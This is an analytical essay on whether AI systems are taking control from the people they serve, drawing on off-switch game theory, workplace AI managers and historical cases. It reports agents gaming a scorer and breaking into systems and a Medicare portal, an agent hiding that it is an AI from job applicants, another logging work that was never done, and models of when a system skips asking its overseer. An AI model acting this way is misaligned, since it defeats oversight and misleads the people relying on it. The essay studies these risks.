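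Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two worked for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents' most common stated reason was to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Fortune (2026) had instead written in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

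It is hard to say whose goal this was. OpenAI wanted an honest measure of its models' skills, while the agents were trying to get a high score. Most of the agents already had the required answer by cheating, but they had read that the scorer also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so their further work added nothing to their scores. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced the cheating.

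Some goals came from other agents. One agent paused because the action it was considering seemed unauthorised, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents set aside their own tasks to gather access and information for what they called the swarm. This resembles the inherited drift in the hedge-fund simulation, except that nobody had arranged for the agents to read one another's records.

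Outsiders have checked little of OpenAI's account of May and June. The investigators' agreement with the company limited them largely to one week in July and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own inquiry from their review.

The other incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then went to Medicare's statistics portal and accessed files it had no permission to read. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on emails that a minister tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from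 the public. Staff noticed the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

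| What people did not know | Who did not know | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Agents were leaving one another messages | Anyone at OpenAI, as far as its account shows | About two weeks |
| The message board existed | Leaders of OpenAI's response on 5 July | At least five weeks after colleagues had seen it |
| The agents had broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI | About nine days |
| An agent had entered the Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to eight weeks |
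| An agent had entered the Medicare portal | The Australian agency | Twelve weeks |

Neither case is a reversal of control. OpenAI failed the knowledge test, but its staff did not depend on these agents. They stopped the tests and locked away the main model once they understood what had happened. In the Hugging Face case, part of the company had the crucial information weeks before the people who needed it. An off-switch was available throughout, but the people who could have used it had no reason to.

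### Why a system might let people stop it

A more capable system might be harder to stop. Almost any goal, however modest, gives a system some reason to stay on. A robot fetching coffee, for example, can't deliver it once someone has switched it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask what could give a system a reason not to disable its off switch.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot whose only goal is to benefit a human, but which is unsure what would do so. The robot can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Switching the robot off is worth zero to the human.

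If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A human who always judges correctly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The robot therefore does better to wait, even though it is fairly confident that the action is good, and it treats a human reaching for the switch as evidence that the action would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

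Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε = 8 − 12ε

This falls to 4 when ε is one third. If she errs more often than that, the robot serves her better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off-switch.

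The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate from the human.

| Chance that the action is bad | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting stops paying if the human errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% of the time |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

When an organisation loses knowledge but its AI system keeps records, the system can have less reason to defer to staff, because they make more mistakes and it has grounds for more confidence. Designers can't solve this by making the system uncertain about everything, because, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes, a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

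The human's two possible mistakes reduce the value of waiting by different amounts. If she rejects a share r of good actions and approves a share a of bad ones, waiting yields 8 − 8r − 4a. The manager who took over at the housing association approves nearly everything, so for him r is close to 0 and a is close to 1. If the planner faced the odds in the example, waiting for his approval would yield about 4, the same as acting at once. He has already lost real authority, and even a planner with exactly his goals would gain nothing by asking him. If asking caused a day's delay, the planner would do better to act without his approval.

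The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Years of an organisation's records would be such a source.

A human who can't see what the system sees may not be worth asking, even if she never makes an avoidable mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example in which a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which one its code works on. Each combination is equally likely, and not running the code has a value of zero.

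| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks the user before running code, her best policy is to say yes only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, the average payoff rises to 1.75. Under the best arrangement, the assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though she reasons perfectly and they want the same outcome.

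If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. But they also find that partial measures, such as giving the human more information or allowing limited communication, can lead the system to defer less. The assistant can describe its code in one word, but the repair planner would have to pass on forty thousand documents, and the manager would have to read them.

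Current AI agents don't generally do such calculations before asking for approval, so these models describe what an ideally helpful system would have reason to do. A designer can also train a system to wait for approval even when waiting has drawbacks. The calculations give a reason to do this, because a system that defers only when it expects to gain will stop deferring to people who have lost track.

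### If AI systems are only tools

Margaryan would reject much of this vocabulary, because she defends describing AI as a tool rather than as a competitor or a collaborator. She cites critics of the idea of human–machine collaboration, who argue that collaborators must be capable of comparable intentions and responsibility, and that AI systems are not. A tool serves the purposes of the person who uses it, so on this view the goal is always human.

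The part of her argument about responsibility still holds after the events of 2026. OpenAI chose the cybersecurity test, reduced the safeguards and set tasks that may have had no solution. Albanese could complain to the company's chief executive, while complaining to the agent would have made no sense.

But a machine can lack purposes of its own in Margaryan's sense and still do things that its owner's purposes don't explain. One test is whether its behaviour would change if the owner wanted something else. If a vendor steers repairs towards contractors in which it holds shares, the steering stops when the vendor changes its mind. But the agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI already wanted them to stay inside the test environment. Shariff's idea of a perfect instrument also fails here, because control over an agent's permitted actions gives little power over an agent that goes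 beyond them. For the repair planner, there is no clear answer, because the people who set its goals have left.

The tool view is also partly a recommendation. Margaryan says that AI should remain firmly under human control, but calling a system a tool does not keep it there. She cites J. C. R. Licklider, an American computer pioneer who imagined in 1960 that people would set the goals while computers did the routine work. She notes that even then he admitted the people still in the loop might serve the machines more than the machines served them.

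## Do AI systems already direct people?

AI systems already tell people what to do at work. They assign shifts and routes and score the results, and in 2026 one recommended that a company dismiss an employee. This doesn't necessarily reverse control, because the person who takes the instructions is often not the principal. A warehouse worker who walks where a scanner sends her may have given up no more control than she had already given her employer. The three tests should therefore be applied twice in each case, once to whoever deploys the system and once to the people who act on its output.

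### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents handle real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company took a three-year lease on the premises and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. The company told Luna to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. SFist (2026) reported when the shop opened that the founders did not expect to make much money.

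Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and held about twenty interviews of five to fifteen minutes each, with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When one remarked that she couldn't see a face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had none. It said that mentioning this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This is a mild example of what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had predicted, that a system might withhold information that would lead people to act against its goal. Luna's principal knew everything, but an applicant who didn't ask could have accepted a job without knowing that an AI would manage her.

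Luna also made mistakes that few human managers would make. The Next Web reports that it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 up for sale, and that it chose a painter based in Afghanistan for the shopfront. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

One failure shows how the staff came to depend on Luna. Customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, which was offline when John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, tried to buy something in June. The employee in the shop could not take any payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and their mugs arrived broken. The employee still knew how to sell a mug and lacked only permission, which Andon Labs could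 have granted at any time.

The company's café in Stockholm had similar trouble. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona, the agent that manages it. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". The staff could recognize Mona's mistakes, so they pass the knowledge test, at least for purchases like these.

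### The dismissal

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that under Luna's employee handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within thirty days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna usually forgave the lateness, and by then the handbook was no longer in its working memory.

Andon Labs eventually intervened, telling Luna to make "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna recommended a formal warning. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, a staff member also told Luna that the employee had already received warnings, and Luna agreed to a dismissal only after further prompting. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

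Accounts of what happened earlier differ. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training over several months, while The Star says Luna routinely forgave the worker. Both could be right if the warnings were informal and Luna had lost track of them along with the handbook. That would explain why a person had to mention them.

The order of events matters for deciding who fired the employee. The handbook prescribes a formal warning as the first step, so Luna's first recommendation followed its own rules closely. Luna changed its recommendation after a person supplied the missing history. The question about the right fit was also leading. A junior manager who heard it from her boss could probably guess the answer he expected.

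Andon Labs announced the case on 14 August as the first it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human, but admitted that it was a single event and that it had needed to remind Luna to act. The company then replayed the situation with seven AI models and said that the most advanced ones reached the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replay began with the same prompts, it tested how the models respond to a strong hint, not whether they would have noticed the lateness on their own. Luna did no better in July, when running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and News Anyway reports that Luna logged this as "no issue".

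In the housing association, the AI agent remembered what the people had forgotten. At Andon Market, the agent lost a policy it had written, but people at the company still knew the policy existed. Wu and colleagues' finding that agents with stored records do worst on recurring local problems is consistent with this. An agent with a poor memory can still manage people, but anyone who remembers more than it does can steer it.

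### How the shop does on the three tests

| | Andon Labs | The shop's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The company did, and it can change it | They had no part in it |
| Who knows the situation? | The company reads Luna's logs, and a monitoring system alerts it when Luna breaks its instructions | They know the shop floor better than Luna does, but Luna makes the plans |
| Who can stop or replace whom? | The company can overrule Luna, change the model or close the shop | They can resign, but Luna's assessment helped to cost one of them a job |

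Andon Labs passes all three tests, so control has not reversed. It has changed Luna's underlying model at least twice, a kind of control no employer has over a human manager. SFist reported that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening. By the time of the dismissal, Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8, according to the company's announcement, which NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces.

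The staff do worse on the tests, as they would in most shops, because few sales assistants choose their employer's goal or can replace their manager. But these workers report to an AI, which was offline when a customer wanted a mug. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers, then decided to fire* reports that people who worked under Luna called the experience "nauseating" and "disgusting". Andon Labs also gives the staff protection that an ordinary employer might not. It formally employs them on guaranteed pay, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) quotes its promise that no one's livelihood "depends on an AI's judgment alone".

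Lichtenberg also reports a much bolder claim by Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, who told a conference of executives in June that the company's agents ran real businesses without any human decision-makers. The dismissal is hard to reconcile with that claim, but Luna's everyday work may fit it better. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website in Luna's name, describes orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignments and changes to employees' schedules that no human approved first. When a checkout tool broke, Luna referred the matter to "the Board". A language model's description of its own conduct is weak evidence, but these decisions are plausible. A busy owner would leave them to any manager, and they determine most of the staff's working week.

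The shop's finances are another reason not to credit Luna with too much control. NDTV reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, and Ynetnews reports that Petersson blamed lenient management and a lack of business sense. A better manager might have sold more candles, but News Anyway puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If the rent comes out of that balance, it accounts for nearly all of the $38,814 loss. People, not Luna, signed the lease, which costs $270,000 over three years, well over twice Luna's entire budget.

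Andon Market is also not typical of ordinary employers. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had no clear purpose except as marketing for the startup. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), about a reporter's visit in September, describes a store with no customers and nothing useful on sale. The company has an interest in a striking story, whether about what agents can do or how they fail. Petersson told Good Morning America that the aim was to measure failures early, not to show that AI should run every store. The case is good evidence that an AI agent can hire and schedule people for months, but it can't show what would happen at a company that had stopped monitoring its agent.

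About 25 journalists at Fortune asked Vendo, another of Andon Labs' agents, to buy supplies for a conference, and tried hard to break it. Vendo refused a request that came with a forged letter on hotel notepaper. It also refused when one journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a human. That refusal is less alarming than it sounds, because the journalist was a customer, and a business can't operate if any customer can shut it down. The request couldn't test whether Vendo would have obeyed Andon Labs. Arguably, a worse failure for control was that Vendo had noted that it had obtained items when it hadn't, so anyone who checked its work by reading its notes would have thought the work was done.

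### Hiring strangers for one task

Luna's staff have contracts and know where they work. On RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026, AI agents instead advertise single tasks and pay people to do them. An agent can order a product on the web, but it needs a person to photograph a building or collect a parcel.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta (2026) examined 303 of the site's listings and found that software had posted 99 of them, about a third, through interfaces meant for programs. Agents chose to post at most that third, because a person can write a script to post a task she thought of herself. The listings also don't show whether anyone did the work. The marketplace's existence is therefore much weaker evidence that agents employ people than its name suggests.

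The study mainly examined abuse. It found listings requesting help with fraud, impersonation, gathering information about targets and manipulating social media, at a median price of $25 per worker. A few simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. A worker who sees only a small part of a scheme may not recognise it, and there may be a person behind it who prefers to have an AI agent make the requests.

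Most such requests are also better described as asking for help than as delegation. Someone who delegates gives another person some authority, such as the right to choose a contractor or to spend up to £5,000. An agent that pays someone to photograph a shop sign gives them no such authority. It is asking for help with something it cannot do itself, much as a tourist asks a passer-by to take a picture. On this view, the requests on RentAHuman mostly show how much agents still cannot do.

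That is right about authority, but a request for help doesn't require the worker to have any discretion or to know what the task is for, as delegation would. The clerks in *Person of Interest* only typed what was on the page, and they preserved the Machine's memory for as long as the company paid them. A RentAHuman worker also fails the goal test, and usually the knowledge test. She easily passes the replacement test, because she can ignore the listing and lose only $25. The person who deployed the agent normally set its goal and can switch it off. Control would be in doubt if the agent kept hiring people after that person had stopped following what it did, as with the ownerless agents that Hu and Fangting imagined.

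### Software that enforces an employer's targets

Far more people take instructions from software that is not usually called an AI agent. Algorithmic management means using software, with or without AI, to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, monitoring work or judging performance. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries. In the United States, 90 per cent of the firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent across the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan.

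Those figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It can include a firm that only records its employees' hours electronically, which doesn't amount to directing them. The managers' worries are more informative. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but their main concerns included unclear accountability and difficulty following the tools' logic. A manager who enforces a score she cannot explain fails the knowledge test, although her employer may still pass it.

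In ride-hailing, the app offers the driver trips, sets or suggests the fare, collects passengers' ratings and can suspend a driver whose ratings fall too low. The driver often has only seconds to accept a trip. The company knows where demand is, what other drivers are doing and what the passenger pays, while the driver knows mainly about her own trips. She did not choose the goal, and if the app is her main source of income she can't easily do without it, so she fails all three tests. But she has lost control to the company, which sets the app's targets and can change them overnight. Margaryan's warning against attributing an owner's power to a machine fully applies here.

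Warehouses had automated dismissals years before Luna's. Lecher (2019), writing in The Verge, described a letter in which an Amazon lawyer said the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override the process. About 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse lost their jobs for low productivity in roughly a year. Andon Labs can still claim to have had the first "AI boss" if the term means a language model that weighs a case in words. For the worker, though, the older system was closer to fully automatic dismissal, because it applied the policy without anyone having to prompt it.

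The supervisor in such a warehouse has the formal authority to stop a dismissal, but she did not set the required rate, may not know how the system calculated it, and has a rate of her own to meet. Real authority over who stays therefore lies largely with the software rather than with her, but ultimately with the company. Both can be true because, as Chin and colleagues point out, control depends on who holds it and at what level.

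Offices have adopted a more informal version. *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire* (Gilman, 2025) reported that bosses were turning to AI for major personnel decisions. A manager who asks a chatbot whether to dismiss someone still sets the goal and can end the conversation. The manager also describes the employee, so the chatbot has only the information the manager provides. It is therefore more likely to repeat the manager's opinion than to take control of the decision. The employee faces the greater risk, because the manager's opinion can look independent once a chatbot has repeated it.

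People can sometimes push back successfully. ClueBot, a program that looks for vandalism on Wikipedia, judged contributors' edits and sometimes overruled them. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) studied weeks of public debate from its approval process, when it was catching about 70 per cent of the edits that people had identified as vandalism. After contributors objected, the developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgements.

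Wikipedia's contributors were in a much better position than drivers or warehouse workers. They could read the debate, most of them shared the goal of removing vandalism, and the encyclopedia would have no new articles without them. As a group they passed all three tests, although the bot could undo any one contributor's edit. A delivery company could also publish its rules and hear appeals, but its drivers have less bargaining power.

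### Advice that people follow

Most of the influence that AI systems have involves no employer, since people freely consult them about their partners, health and work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that this advice displaces people's own judgement, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study came partly from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

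They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions depart from her values. By this definition, someone who has Claude write a dull letter that she would have written anyway is not disempowered. They then rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user, whether or not it showed signs of having done so.

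| What may be distorted | Example | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's theory that others are persecuting her | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | Claude pronounces on a partner's character, and the user adopts the verdict | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude scripts a personal message, and the user sends it unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

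Each rate was below one in a thousand, though the rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. One in 6,000 is about 250 conversations in a sample of 1.5 million. An assistant with many millions of users would often have that many such conversations, but most users would still be unaffected.

The scripted messages are the most relevant to control. Some users asked what to say to a partner or relative, received a complete message, and appeared to send it unchanged. A few came back regretting it and said the message had not sounded like them. In these cases, people followed a system's proposal word for word in a matter that only they could judge.

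Yet the user knew far more than Claude did, because she had lived with her partner for years and Claude had only a few paragraphs from one side of a quarrel. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal defers to a better-informed agent, but here people deferred to a worse-informed adviser, perhaps because it was articulate and always available. The user set the immediate goal by asking and could have stopped at any point, so she passes the goal and replacement tests. She could also have passed the knowledge test if she had relied on what she knew. Claude held real authority for one message, and nothing forced her to defer again the next day.

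Users also gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted judgement or a script, but users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. This may be because a person can regret a message once her partner has answered it, but may never find out that a theory about her neighbours is wrong.

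If a developer trains a system to earn approval, these ratings could work like the market for looms in Butler's novel. Mill owners bought better looms without wanting to depend on them, and users may rate confident verdicts highly without wanting to give up their judgement. The next version would then offer more such verdicts, although nobody had chosen that goal. Sharma and colleagues' data show the higher ratings but not that training on ratings caused the behaviour, and developers can train against it.

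The observational data also don't show what users did after most conversations, or what they would have done without Claude. Someone who sends a scripted message might otherwise have sent a worse one, or copied her sister's advice just as closely. An AI model rated the conversations, so the rates depend on how well it recognised a distorted belief from one side of a chat. The potential for disempowerment rose over time, but this could reflect changes in who uses Claude or what they are willing to tell it, as well as changes in the advice. Randomly giving some people an assistant that asks questions before it drafts anything would provide better evidence of cause and effect.

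Experiments on persuasion are better at showing causation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are stronger evidence of influence than opinions reported in a questionnaire, which may change back within hours, because donors gave up money they could have kept.

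The AI systems had no authority over these donors and did not pay them, as an agent on RentAHuman would have to. They also did not need a shared history with the donors. The donors could refuse, and presumably many did, but people who can refuse may still do what somebody else's system was designed to get them to do. The people who ran the study decided that the systems should raise money. A charity could openly make the same decision, and so could a company whose agent needs a reluctant manager to approve its budget.

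## What do human servants who came to rule their masters show?

Kings and governments relied on people who knew more than they did long before software existed. The sociologist Max Weber thought that such people usually had the advantage over their masters. In extracts included in *The Anthropology of the State*, he places the political master "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is a king, an elected president, a parliament, or a people with the right to vote officials out. The official works full time in one field, knows its rules and has its files, while the master has many fields to cover and little time for any of them.

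Officials add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber accepted that diplomacy and military planning need some secrecy, but thought officials defended it fanatically where it had no such purpose. They resist parliamentary inquiries in particular, because a badly informed parliament is weak. A commentary in Harper's, *Weber* (2009), applies this to Germany before and during the First World War. It argues that secrecy mostly hid officials' mistakes, so nobody corrected them and the war effort suffered.

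Even an absolute monarch could fail to control his own officials. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and according to Weber his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought a constitutional king was better able to control his officials because he also hears public criticism of them, while an absolute monarch hears about them only from the officials themselves. Frederick probably had a political problem as well as a lack of expertise. Prussian landowners lived off serf labour, and he needed them as army officers.

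G. W. F. Hegel gave a more abstract account of dependence in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). Two people each want the other to recognise them as independent, and they fight until one gives in from fear of death and becomes the other's bondsman. The bondsman's recognition means little to the master, who doesn't respect him. The master also deals with the world only through the bondsman's work and consumes the results. The bondsman learns to shape things and comes to see his own mind in what he has made, so he gains the independence that the master wanted. Hegel was writing about self-consciousness, and he did not claim that the bondsman ends up giving the orders. Because an AI system may not be conscious, only the master's growing dependence carries over to the case of AI.

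### The mayors of the palace

The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what is now France, the Low Countries and western Germany, from the late fifth century. Their mayor of the palace originally headed the royal household. Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, observes that early Germanic rulers governed through companions and court servants whose authority nobody had precisely defined. A mayor who managed the king's estates and controlled access to him could therefore greatly expand his job without breaking a rule.

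The mayors were able to take power because some kings were children. When Dagobert I died in 639, he left two young sons, and mayors governed on their behalf. Several later kings also came to the throne young or died early, while the mayors began to pass their office from father to son. From 687, the family later known as the Carolingians dominated the kingdom for three generations. They gave land to armed followers, who then depended on the mayor rather than the king for their living.

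When Theuderic IV died in 737, Charles Martel, the mayor of the palace, didn't replace him, and the Frankish government ran without a king for six years. Charles's sons put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne in 743, probably because they faced revolts and wanted to rule in a king's name.

Einhard, who served at the court of Pepin's son Charlemagne, later wrote that the last Merovingian kings had long hair, a beard, a throne and one modest estate. In his account, the king received ambassadors and gave them the answers that his mayor had taught him. Einhard had good reason to exaggerate, because his patron's family had taken the crown, and some of the last Merovingians had more power than he described. In 697, for example, the court of Childebert III ruled against a mayor's son in a property dispute.

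Around 750, Charles's son Pepin sent envoys to ask Pope Zacharias whether it was right for the Franks to have kings without power. According to annals written about forty years later under Pepin's descendants, the pope answered that the man who had the power should have the title. Pepin became king in 751. He cut off Childeric's hair, the mark of the royal family, and sent him to a monastery.

For decades before that, control among the Franks had been reversed, with one family holding formal authority and another holding real authority. The royal title still gave the first family some protection. In the 650s an earlier mayor, Grimoald, put his own son on the throne, and his rivals had him killed. The Carolingians waited about a century before trying again, and they sought the pope's approval first.

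### The slave soldiers of Egypt

Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, didn't trust the soldiers he had inherited. He bought boys instead, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Such soldiers were called Mamluks, from an Arabic word for "owned". They converted to Islam, trained together in barracks and were usually freed afterwards. They had no relatives or land in Egypt, so they depended entirely on al-Salih, and they stayed loyal to him as long as he lived.

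He died in November 1249, while a crusading army under Louis IX of France was advancing up the Nile. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, and a few senior officials hid the death and sent out orders with his forged signature. They kept this up for about three months, until his heir, Turanshah, arrived from northern Mesopotamia. By then the Mamluks had beaten the crusaders at Mansura.

Turanshah gave the best posts to followers he had brought with him. The Mamluks were loyal to the man who had bought, trained and paid them, and Turanshah had done none of this. They killed him in May 1250. Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, ruled for a few months before a Mamluk commander named Aybak took the throne. The Mamluks also found titles useful, so for a while they kept a small boy from the old dynasty as joint sultan. They governed Egypt until 1517.

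The Mamluk sultans had the same trouble with inheritance, because a regiment's loyalty did not pass to the next ruler. Baybars, the Mamluk who became sultan in 1260, left the throne to his son in 1277, and his officers forced the son out two years later. The repair planner has a milder form of this defect, since it still follows the wishes of a board whose members have all left.

The civilian clerks who kept Egypt's tax registers knew more about government than the Mamluks did. They worked first for the old dynasty and then for the new one.

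### Why civil servants seldom take over

Britain's permanent officials are much like those clerks. A minister may take over a department she has never worked in, from officials' point of view a newcomer among people who have spent twenty years there. By convention, she can't normally read the policy papers of a previous government from another party, though the officials who wrote them can. They settle many details she never hears about, as Aghion and Tirole's model of authority would predict. Yet they don't choose the government's main aims. Officials carried out both the nationalisation of the railways in 1948 and their sale in the 1990s because ministers had decided on each.

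Being indispensable doesn't by itself give servants power over their masters. Weber pointed out that if it did, slaves would have ruled wherever an economy depended on their labour. His account suggests several reasons why officials who know more than their rulers stay subordinate. They live on a salary and don't own the money or equipment they use. No single official can start or stop the whole administration. Others are always hoping for promotion, so a ruler can easily replace anyone inconvenient. Weber's exceptions are officials with their own wealth and standing, such as the Prussian conservatives who defied the Kaiser over a canal in 1899.

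*Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, also mentions written rules, appointment by qualification and a professional ethos. Written rules make officials easier to replace, because a newcomer can learn them. According to Weber, a modern official owes loyalty to the purpose of the office and not to a particular person, as a vassal did. This lets a new ruler keep the existing officials, but it also makes them useful to the wrong people. Weber notes that an enemy who occupies a country needs to change only the officials at the top.

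| | Mayors of the palace, by 737 | Mamluks in 1250 | British civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Some, through the royal household | Few; civilian clerks had the tax registers | Most of them |
| Revenue | Large estates of their own and the king's | Income from land assigned to officers | A salary from funds that Parliament votes |
| Arms | Their own followers | The best troops in Egypt | None |
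| Continuity | One family for three generations | Shared training and a steady supply of recruits | Careers that outlast ministers |
| What the master had lost | Land, soldiers and adult experience | The loyalty of the army | Detailed knowledge |

In these cases, the servants who took the throne had soldiers and their own revenue, while those with the best records did not take it. Three cases can't establish a rule. Better information gave officials influence over particular decisions, as Frederick found with serfdom.

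The repair planner has neither soldiers nor revenue, so it looks more like a clerk than a mayor, though a clerk is easier to replace. A minister can move one official while thousands of others carry on, but Weber thought that nobody could improvise a substitute for the whole administration. If one AI system does the work of an entire department, the people in charge can't replace it piece by piece. They must either keep it or face the chaos that Weber expected when an administration stops.

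### Do smarter servants take more?

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people might lose their influence over the future without a sudden takeover. AI systems would get better at pursuing things easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of reported crimes, while people got less of what they really wanted. Some systems might also seek influence and hold on to it.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this doesn't fit what economists have learned about agents. His argument concerns agency rent, which is what an agent gains at the principal's expense because the principal cannot fully observe or replace it. A building manager who goes home at three every afternoon because nobody checks is collecting agency rent. Hanson thinks rents plausibly grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so if agents accomplish twice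 as much, both they and the principal end up with about twice as much.

Hanson lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents who have no close substitutes and agents who can coordinate, but he does not include intelligence. Economists' models usually assume that the agent reasons perfectly, and the rents agents earn in them still tend to be modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubts that the child would do worse with cleverer ones.

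The list is less reassuring than his conclusion. A planner that holds the only usable records of five years of repairs has no close substitute, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated through a message board. An AI system doesn't need unusual intelligence to coordinate with others or to become hard to replace, and a capable one could easily do both.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied to Hanson with examples of real child monarchs. Edward V of England was twelve, the age in Hanson's example, when his uncle and protector deposed him in 1483 and became Richard III. Athitayawong, king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, was ten when his chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study places where courts enforce contracts and punish fraud, and that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it.

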